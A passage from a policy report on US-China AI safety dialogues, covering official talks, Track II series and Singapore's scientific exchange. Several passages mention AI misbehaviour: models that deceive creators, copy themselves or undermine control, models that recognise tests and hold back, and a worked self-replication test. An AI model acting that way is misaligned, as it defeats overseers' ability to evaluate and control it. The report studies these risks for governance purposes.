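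As of 4 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a meeting of technical experts under the new dialogue. The accounts of the New York, Washington and Shenzhen talks mention presidents, ministers and a vice-premier, but no session between people who test AI models. Such a session could have taken place without publicity.

Both governments had promised an exchange by or in November. The Korea Times took this to mean the presidents' meeting, and Bessent's speech supports that reading. The promise may therefore count as kept, but an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran cannot have covered testing methods in much depth.

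The United States and China have agreed to an incident channel, but there is no public sign that either has named contacts for it or used it. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, the next obvious occasion for AI talks. Neither side has announced a separate date or place for the dialogue.

### What the venues contributed

In 2026 the two leaders wanted to talk and did so without a neutral host. They took turns traveling, with Trump in Beijing, Xi in Washington, Trump in Shenzhen and Xi due in Miami, so no visit looked like a concession for long. In 2024, meeting in Geneva could not make up for the lack of an agreed agenda. Trade negotiators succeeded there a year later with no more elaborate a venue, but they had authority and a common aim.

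The 2026 talks do not show that home cities work better, because the venue was only one of several things that had changed since 2024. Singer observes that China had begun to invest more in AI safety and that the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results of those tests resembled his company's own. New models had also found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, which gave officials on both sides a concrete danger to discuss. Better-prepared delegations with those concerns might have done equally well in Geneva.

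The 2026 meetings in the two countries' own cities have also produced less technical work than their announcements suggest. The 2024 Geneva meeting had faults, but it brought officials from technology agencies together for a day to discuss only AI. None of the 2026 meetings is known to have done that.

Relations in 2026 were unusually warm, too. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar quoted by NDTV, called their meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change relations substantively. The goodwill survived a new chip rule that Washington had issued three days before the meeting. It may not last the winter, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are signalling that they will press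 for stricter export controls. Leaders who call each other friends can easily arrange a visit to Washington or Beijing, but in the spring of 2025, when they were raising tariffs every few days, their negotiators met in Switzerland.

Hosting AI talks at summits also ties them to the presidents' calendar. Every official exchange on AI that the two governments publicised in 2026 took place at a leaders' summit or within a few days of one. When the war with Iran delayed Trump's trip to Beijing, the announcement of the dialogue was delayed too. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) forecast four summits that year, an exceptional number. Specialists who met only when the presidents did would have far fewer chances in an ordinary year.

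The two countries' armed forces have avoided this problem without a neutral host. Officers who handle safety at sea and in the air met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, and a group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These meetings have a fixed subject and regular participants, and by the end of the Shanghai session the officers had agreed on topics for 2027. An expert group on AI could copy this arrangement in the two countries' own cities.

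Either government can stop the official talks to punish the other, as Beijing did with the maritime talks in 2022. Moving the meetings to a third country would not remove that risk, since official experts would still need permission to travel. It would help, though, if both governments still wanted the specialists to meet but neither wanted to host the other's delegation.

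## Unofficial US–China AI dialogues: where they meet and why

In May 2024, the same week that American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, a less publicised group from the two countries met in Thailand to discuss how armed forces should test AI. The meeting was one of several unofficial dialogues on AI, some of which began years before the governments started talking. Their organisers can choose venues more freely than governments because they have fewer questions of rank and protocol to settle. They have chosen places including Munich, Venice, London and Beijing, but none of the meetings described below took place in Singapore.

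### Thailand: testing military AI

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who remained anonymous. Both spoke before they left for Thailand, so their stories come from earlier rounds.

The group took up AI around 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to start from broad principles, and the Americans used invented scenarios to argue that principles would not help in a real incident. In one role-play between two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The attack is an algorithm's mistake, but the players soon recognised that nobody would believe this when the two countries were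 tense rivals.

Such a claim would be credible only if the government had already worked on safety standards and been open about how it tested its weapons. The former official thinks this was "a big eye-opener" for the Chinese side, who saw that they would have to discuss details. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in 2026 has the same weakness.

The group ran into new disputes when it turned to details. By about 2020 it was drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and Shanahan found that the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". They understood the difference only after both wrote down their definitions. Even the word "system" was a problem, because the Chinese term might be translated back into English as "platform".

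The sharpest exchange was about how often a weapon could be allowed to fail. A Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level", and the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident. He replied by asking what the loss would be: "One dead American?" The former official wasn't sure whether the participant was joking.

In Thailand the Americans hoped to finalise draft standards for testing military AI. The former official was most interested in what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other investigate its armed forces, so the group wanted standards that would assure the other side that someone had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until the problem was fixed.

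The draft probably became a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of work. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper's 22 practices, which include testing systems in conditions close to those of actual use, continuing to test them after deployment, and looking for catastrophic errors in strategic command systems. The summary's only recommendation on accidents is that governments "consider establishing standards" for investigating them. It gives no acceptable error rate, so the experts apparently did not agree on what test result would be good enough.

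The earlier code of conduct may also have been published, as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, which came out of a two-year consultation with a very similar membership. The centre, a private mediation organisation based in Geneva, says it wanted to get away from public positions and see whether discreet talks could find common ground.

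The former official told DefenseScoop that every meeting surely included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get their ideas to the Chinese government faster. That attitude is sensible for people explaining published ideas about testing, but it would be too risky for an engineer who knows the weaknesses of an unreleased model.

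### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS. Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defence who has led the American team, told a Brookings audience that the two sides meet in person in third countries (Brookings, 2025).

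The ninth, twelfth and fourteenth rounds were held in Munich. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the hosts as neutral countries, but Germany is a NATO member with large American bases. All three rounds took place in February, around the time of the annual Munich Security Conference, which brings ministers and security experts to the city. Many of the participants probably had other business there, as defence ministers do at the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore. This timing saves a lot of travel for a group that numbered about 40 at the most recent Munich rounds.

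The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, one by each team. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared definitions that their governments' agencies had already published rather than trying to write shared ones, so nobody had to give up a national position or reveal anything secret. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) reports that two years later the teams had moved on to terms for "loss of control" over an AI system, ways of ranking AI risks, and misuse by non-state actors.

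The two teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war, including the rules against targeting civilians and causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. By spring 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over that decision when they met in Lima that November.

The order of events suggests that the dialogue had some influence but doesn't prove it, since the United States already held that position. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by giving Beijing's advisers time to get used to the idea. Brookings says the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments become confident enough to address such questions directly.

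In a podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva in 2026, R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says officials rarely have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, and rely on outsiders to explore ideas that governments can later disown. Ryan Hass, another participant, adds that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

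Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had just appeared together on stage at a UN conference on AI and security. After seven years, the two institutions evidently thought they could risk some publicity. Geneva was a good place for it because the audience included diplomats from other countries, many of whom worry about where US–China relations are heading.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

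The third series brings together scientists to discuss the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI or use it to cause a catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, four prominent computer scientists, convened the first meeting in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies' laboratories, organises the series. IDAIS, as it is known, publishes a statement after each meeting:

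| Date | Place | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines that AI developers must not cross |
| September 2024 | Venice | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and funds for research on verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Safety checks on developers, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
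| April 2026 | London | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The red lines are the series' clearest result. The Beijing statement calls for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. Its 24 signatories included British government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Six months later in Venice, the scientists proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross those lines. In Shanghai they asked for an international body to help verify compliance.

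These recommendations come from people who can't enforce them. But a red line gives a technical dialogue something to work on, such as deciding what test would show that a model can copy itself.

### Do statements made in China differ?

Of the five statements, those signed in China are no vaguer, and no kinder to the Chinese government, than the one signed in Italy. The Beijing statement, with its outright bans, is among the bluntest. The Shanghai statement says that some current AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and it would make safety checks compulsory for developers, including Chinese ones.

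The Venice statement goes further on institutions. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces its recommendations, which include an international body that could make market access conditional on meeting safety standards, and research funds that would eventually equal a third of global spending on AI research and development. It is hard to attribute this level of detail to the Italian venue, because the later Shanghai statement also calls for international verification. The venue may still have played a part, since outside inspectors and trade penalties are sensitive subjects in Beijing.

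The London statement is the only one of the five that is mainly about malicious people using AI rather than AI systems escaping control. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text in English and Chinese. The scientists expect non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They say the United States and China in particular must coordinate, and they want a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to require testing and delay the release of dangerous models. The change of subject owes more to what the newest models could do by April 2026 than to the move from Shanghai to London.

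The venue had a clearer effect on who took part. After both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing but not at Ditchley Park or in Venice. In Venice the scientists presented their work to policymakers and experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers' accounts of the five meetings mention no session with senior American officials, and the series has never met in the United States.

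### Advice to organisers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for people setting up meetings of this kind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published it on 31 October 2023. The guide draws on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, on a 1975 meeting about the hazards of genetic engineering, and on handbooks of Track II diplomacy. Guest, Aird and Heide had little direct experience of AI safety dialogues.

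They recommend a comfortable place that is easy to reach, with simple visa rules and chances to share meals and excursions. It should also be relatively neutral, so that neither side seems to be in control. They name Singapore and Switzerland because each has fairly good relations with both the United States and China.

Organisers of all three series have taken a loose view of neutrality. Thailand is an American treaty ally, though it also has close ties with Beijing and has let Chinese visitors enter without a visa since March 2024. Meetings have also taken place in Britain, Germany and Italy, which are NATO members, and in China itself. These choices don't seem to have kept the scientists away. Switzerland hosted two early meetings of the recommended kind. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, citing the Financial Times, reports that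 staff from the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Company scientists have more confidential information to protect than retired officials, so they may have had more reason to be careful about the venue.

The guide proposes a confidentiality rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. It also suggests that organisers consider keeping some names private and publishing a summary. The three series largely work this way, though some are more public than others. IDAIS names its signatories, whose reputations add weight to the statement, while DefenseScoop's sources asked it not to publish until the Thai meeting was over.

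The guide also favours inviting people from third countries, which makes a meeting feel less like a contest between two sides. But most countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so the extra participants can make the Chinese feel outnumbered. Among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one besides the US and China that is not a clear American ally. IDAIS includes scientists from many countries, and two Singaporeans signed the Venice statement, including the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Brookings and Tsinghua have kept their dialogue to two teams, against the guide's advice, and still meet.

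The guide recommends that interpreters know machine learning as well as both languages, and that experts compile glossaries. Experience supports this advice better than any other part of the guide. Participants in Shanahan's group misunderstood each other for a long time, and Brookings and Tsinghua made terminology a main part of their work. Even "safety" is hard to translate, because the usual Chinese word, *anquan*, also means security.

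The guide's advice is hardest to follow on knowledge that makes AI more powerful, because a researcher who explains how to make a model safe may also reveal how to build a better one. This could help a rival, speed up development or spread the knowledge more widely, and employers who fear it may not let their staff attend. The guide suggests setting rules against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who can be trusted to follow them, and focusing on concepts. A later paper, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, adds that participants could reveal how strong their country's offensive AI is, which governments may want to keep secret.

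Discussing glossaries, red lines and general testing practices carries little of this risk. There is no public sign of a leak from any of the three series, though a leak might never become public. But the safeguards can limit engineers to discussing concepts, so they can't compare how they tested a particular model, which is much of what a technical dialogue is for.

Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding military uses, because people tend to see national security as a contest. The remark about the dead American illustrates this concern. Yet the two military series produced the glossaries and the testing practices, which are more detailed than most of what the scientists have agreed on. Guest and colleagues wrote their guide for dialogues about AI that escapes control, and they accept that other kinds of dialogue may need different rules.

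Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so IDAIS is not an independent test of the guide.

### Did the dialogues put AI on the leaders' agenda?

An anonymous participant in the Thai meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track II talks. The participant argued that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. Former officials helped by talking to their old colleagues, sometimes over a beer.

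Ideas from these talks could plausibly reach both governments. Shanahan's team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Guest and colleagues point out that Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs. This limits what they can say but makes it more likely that someone in Beijing will hear what was discussed.

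The claim that AI would otherwise have been left out is much harder to accept. It comes from somebody with an interest in the talks' reputation, and Biden and Xi would have had good reason to discuss AI in November 2023 even without the dialogues. ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year, and two weeks before the presidents met, China had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit and signed its declaration. The dialogues more plausibly influenced which AI subjects seemed safe to raise.

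The unofficial dialogues did not ensure that officials were ready to discuss the same topics. After nearly five years of meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua, the governments' delegations still arrived in Geneva in 2024 with different ideas of what the talks were for. It is also unclear whether the unofficial dialogues influenced the official one in 2026. The Munich round in February and the London statement in April both dealt with misuse by non-state actors. In May the American treasury secretary named addressing such misuse as the aim of the new official dialogue, but he could have got the idea from news reports about the latest models.

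Sceptics object, more basically, that the people at these meetings don't control the weapons. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that China's public rhetoric on military AI doesn't match the private reality. It says the United States has asked for talks but still knows very little about how thoroughly the Chinese armed forces test their AI or how they try to prevent accidents. On this view, 22 agreed testing practices may show what Chinese academics think but nothing about what the People's Liberation Army does.

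That objection is strong against anyone who treats the white paper as a Chinese commitment, but weaker against Edelman's claim that the dialogues supply ideas governments can pick up later, because an idea can be useful before an army adopts it. Organisers also choose people who are likely to cooperate, as the guide recommends, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in either capital. Some people and organisations are involved in more than one series. Fu Ying signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai and spoke at the Munich round of 2025. The Berggruen Institute, a private research organisation, helped pay for the Brookings dialogue and hosted the scientists in Venice. Two series may therefore reach similar conclusions because they share members and funding.

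### Meeting in China, or online

Several other dialogue series meet in China. In October 2025 American and Chinese experts spent four days in Beijing discussing chips, AI and wireless networks. In December another group went there to discuss nuclear deterrence and AI's effects on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting. A Chinese think tank and Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, co-organised it, so organisations from a third country can help run talks that their country doesn't host.

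The main reason to meet in a capital is access to officials. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* describes a visit on which the American participants, after their unofficial talks, met China's executive vice foreign minister and representatives of the army's Academy of Military Sciences. They would have been very unlikely to get those meetings in Singapore. The academy is a research body, so meeting its representatives only partly answers the complaint that China's military won't talk.

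Meetings in the United States would give Chinese experts similar access, but they may struggle to enter the country. The October group asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors to get conference visas and to stop unjustified refusals, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). As long as that problem lasts, alternating between the two countries is difficult, and organisers who don't want every meeting in China need a third country.

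The dialogues can also take place online. In April 2025, a day after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, experts from Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment discussed AI by video (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host*, 2025). A video call needs no visas or host, but participants can't continue the conversation over dinner, and it is a poor setting for saying anything they wouldn't want recorded.

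The October group said official contacts were so inadequate that unofficial talks were often the only working venue for serious exchange. It wanted the two governments to discuss compatible ways of testing AI models, and experts from leading laboratories to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control over AI. It also recommended inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks, which would make Singapore a participant as well as a possible host.

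## Singapore's scientific exchange on AI safety, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI specialists from 11 countries to agree on which safety research the world most needs. It did so again in May 2026. American and Chinese specialists worked on the same technical text both times, which makes the exchange the nearest thing to a trial run of the US–China talks that people propose for Singapore. The meetings were not strictly US–China dialogues, because people from many other countries took part and nobody negotiated for a government.

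### The April 2025 meeting

The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on Saturday 26 April 2025, during the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Singapore's digital minister put attendance at ICLR at about 8,500 and said she believed it had never met in Asia. Researchers who had flown in for ICLR could attend the exchange without making a separate trip.

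A committee of eight planned the exchange. Three worked at American universities: Max Tegmark at MIT, and Dawn Song and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj came from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong came from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, helped coordinate the writing.

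The committee wrote a draft before the guests arrived. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and 33 governments backed, and on research agendas from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the British AI safety institute. All the participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to comments made on paper and at the meeting. The result was the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which sorts technical safety research into three areas:

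- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe an AI system's harms might be.
- Development: specifying how a system should behave, building it that way, and checking that it does.
- Control: monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research. It also marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would lose little by sharing what it knows. It compares this sharing to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety.

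### The May 2026 meeting

The second exchange ran from 17 to 19 May 2026 at a hotel on Sentosa, the island where Trump and Kim had met, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). ICLR was in Brazil that year, so the organisers could not rely on drawing its attendees. More than 100 people from 13 countries still came.

A new edition of the Consensus came out in July. Its main change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the accidents and misuse that developers fail to prevent. The 2025 edition treated this as a small part of control. The new edition gives it more prominence because misuse had grown quickly, especially cyberattacks and fake sexual images. Research on resilience includes faster ways to patch vulnerable software, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

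The 2026 edition also pays more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It estimates that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and warns that users can remove their safeguards. Another new concern is that some models can tell when they are being tested, so they might behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, drawing on what developers said about their own practice. "Least privilege", for example, means giving an agent access only to the files and tools its task requires, and "interruptibility" means that an operator can stop it partway through. For each principle, the report describes relevant guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It finds that practice is much less mature for groups of agents that work together. The break-in at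 Hugging Face that July showed that this gap was a real problem.

### Who took part

The two lists of contributors differ most in who came from China:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members, by institution | 3 US, 2 Canada, 2 China, 1 Singapore | 5 China, 4 US, 3 Singapore, 2 Canada |
| Large American AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
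| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese research bodies | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang University, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT |
| US government | One person from New York City's technology office | None |
| Other governments (examples) | Safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea; EU AI Office | The same, plus India's information technology ministry |

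The number of contributors from mainland Chinese companies and research bodies rose from 13 to 18. These figures exclude Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes international work on AI safety and sent people both times. The arrival of Chinese companies matters more than the total, because their staff know how the country's leading models are built and tested, and academics may not. Huawei, which is under American export restrictions, would be awkward to include in a similar meeting in Washington.

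No US federal agency appears on either list. A few people on the 2026 list have no affiliation given, and an official could have attended without contributing to the report, so the lists don't prove that no US officials attended. But the safety institutes of three American allies contributed in both years, and their American counterpart did not. China had a semi-official presence in 2026 through two people from CAICT, a research academy under its industry ministry.

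The exchange falls somewhere between Track II and Track 1.5, because some participants worked for governments but, according to the 2025 edition, all of them gave their own views.

### Why priorities are easier to agree on than rules

Research priorities are easier to agree on than rules. If one scientist wants more work on open-weight models and another wants more on cyberattacks, a list can include both without either giving anything up. A rule forbids something that somebody wants to do, and it also requires a way to detect violations, which a research agenda doesn't.

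Agreeing on research priorities also lets people postpone the question of how much risk is acceptable, which the scientists in Geneva in 1958 could not do. The Consensus treats thresholds for dangerous abilities as a subject for more research, so people who would set them at very different levels can sign it and leave the hardest part of the work for later.

Singapore has had less success in getting the United States and China to agree on rules. In September 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined a declaration on frontier AI that Finland and Norway had initiated. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the declaration called for mandatory testing before release and asked governments to explore an international institution to set standards. Neither the United States nor China joined, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins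 EU and other nations in call for control*, and Singapore was the only Asian country to join. Scientists can sign a report without their government's approval, so the comparison with the exchange is not quite fair.

Singaporean ministers have suggested starting with science. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that countries could develop comparable tests and report serious incidents quickly even while they disagree about governance (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, said the aim was not "to make every country regulate AI in the same way" (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In October Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to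 strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The 2026 Consensus also recommends shared reporting, but the idea is common and Wong may have got it elsewhere.

### Which research rivals can share

Agreeing that a subject deserves research is different from doing the research with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways in which joint work could backfire. It could make AI in general more capable, help the rival to catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do damage. They apply these four tests to four areas of research:

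| Area | Main dangers | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors learn about chips and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts; develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols: written standards and good practice | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
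| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A partner uses them to build stronger models, or tampers with them | Share general testing software first |
| Evaluation: tests of what a model can do | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or sensitive knowledge about weapons and hacking | Start with harmless abilities; keep test data private |

They judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't advise against any of the four. This is a problem for the usual proposal that Americans and Chinese should begin by comparing tests. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also make the model more useful. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the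 instruction into their products.

Protocols look more promising as a first subject. One example Bucknall and colleagues give is a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 seems to lack. To write a definition, the two sides would have to decide which events to report and what information to share, but neither would have to give the other access to a model.

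The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the AI systems they protect.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument rather than experiment, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. The ratings are also not independent of the Singapore meetings. Bengio and Sören Mindermann co-wrote the paper and helped to write both editions of the Consensus, both of which cite the paper.

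A second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), examines the concerns the two countries have already stated. The researchers collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They labelled individual passages by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any differences in their ratings.

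Researchers found at least moderate overlap between the United States and China on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries want developers to tell users more about how a system works, and both worry about unreliable systems. They also agree on involving many groups in governance and on using AI to improve safety.

These results are useful for drafting an agenda, but they are dated. President Biden's executive order on AI was one of the richest American sources, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The sample also has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the American company documents come from only three developers. Above all, two governments can use similar words about reliability and still refuse to discuss it with each other.

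### A worked example: can a model copy itself?

One of the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 is an AI model copying itself onto another computer. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory want to compare how well their models can do this. They agree on a task in which each laboratory puts its own model on a sealed network in its own building and tells it to get a copy of itself running on a second machine. An attempt succeeds only if the copy can answer a question.

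They would also need to report the test in the same way. The 2026 Consensus suggests recording the version of the system, its tools and environment, the task, the techniques used to draw out its abilities, the definition of success, and the reasoning that connects the result to a real danger.

The number of attempts also matters. If the American model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in roughly one in 20 such tests. After only 20 straight failures, the laboratory could not rule out a rate of 14 per cent. Agreeing to run 100 attempts reveals no secrets and stops either side from presenting a short test as reassuring.

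Now suppose the Chinese model succeeds 12 times. Each laboratory has learned something about the other's model without seeing its weights (the numbers that store what it learned), its training data or its code. The American model may have scored 0 rather than 12 because it is less capable, because its testers didn't try hard enough, or because it recognised the test and held back. In 2026 Apollo Research, a testing organisation, decided that it couldn't draw reliable conclusions about whether one of Anthropic's models was well behaved, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

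The laboratories could rule out a lack of effort by showing each other how they prompted and equipped their models. But Bucknall and colleagues think rivals have the most reason to protect this information. Without it, the shared method can show that the Chinese model can do a task at least some of the time, but it can't set an upper limit on the model's ability. The method also can't show that the laboratory tested the same model it sells, which would take a separate method of verification.

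Another drawback of the test is that anyone who wanted a self-copying model could use the score to measure their progress. A less dangerous subject would be a more sensible start. The Singapore AI safety institute's page for the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), describes the institute's joint test with its South Korean counterpart of whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data. American and Chinese testers could run a similar test without teaching each other anything dangerous.

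A neutral institute could help by keeping the test questions. If developers see the questions in advance, their models may learn the answers, and neither laboratory would want the other to hold them. Singapore's institute could publish practice questions and keep the real ones secret, though both sides might then want to steal them.

### What Singapore adds

American and Chinese scientists can work together without Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues report that they write more AI papers with each other than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 Americans have had more co-authors from China on safety papers than from any other foreign country. But individual researchers can't easily arrange a meeting that also includes companies from both countries and several governments' safety institutes.

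Technical meetings on AI between US and Chinese researchers are easier to attend in Singapore because citizens of both countries can enter without a visa. An organiser can therefore invite a doctoral student or an engineer as easily as a famous professor.

Singapore also supplies administrative staff. The 2026 secretariat had four members from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark leads. An organisation with good contacts on each side could therefore help the hosts find the right participants, which may be more useful than providing a venue.

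IMDA's staff also helped write the text. That goes beyond good offices, and in talks between governments it would look like mediation. Nobody seems to mind when the text is a list of research topics, but if the Americans and Chinese were drafting a common test for their own models, they might prefer a host that left the writing to them.

When Singapore does write, it can draw on its own researchers. People from its universities and its safety institute attended both meetings, and several countries' safety institutes have used Project Moonshot, a testing tool from a Singaporean foundation, in a joint exercise. In 2024 Singapore worked with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, on a contest to find faults in AI models in Asian languages. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA staff, lists China among the countries involved. Singapore has therefore already run at least one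 practical test with American and Chinese participation, though on a fairly uncontroversial subject.

Singapore's public funding for AI research is modest by the standards of large AI companies. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) describes a plan to spend more than S$1 billion by 2030, with responsible AI as one of several priorities. Teo (2026) acknowledged in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors and would try to be trusted instead.

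Teo also worried about depending on AI systems that a few foreign companies control and that Singapore cannot fully inspect. Singapore therefore benefits when developers from any country make their models safe, which gives the US and China a reason to believe that its interest in safety is sincere. Singapore also has a commercial motive, since Teo wants AI companies to set up there and called safety a vital part of what the country offers businesses.

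The exchange cannot give researchers the months together that they had at Laxenburg. The nearest equivalent in Singapore is a fellowship run by a local organisation, the Singapore AI Safety Hub. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* runs from 21 September to 4 December 2026 and offers housing, a monthly stipend of S$5,000 and up to US$30,000 for computing on each project. Its mentors come from institutions including Tsinghua, Fudan, Oxford and the National University of Singapore. The first group finishes today, so it is too early to judge its research.

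### Whose consensus?

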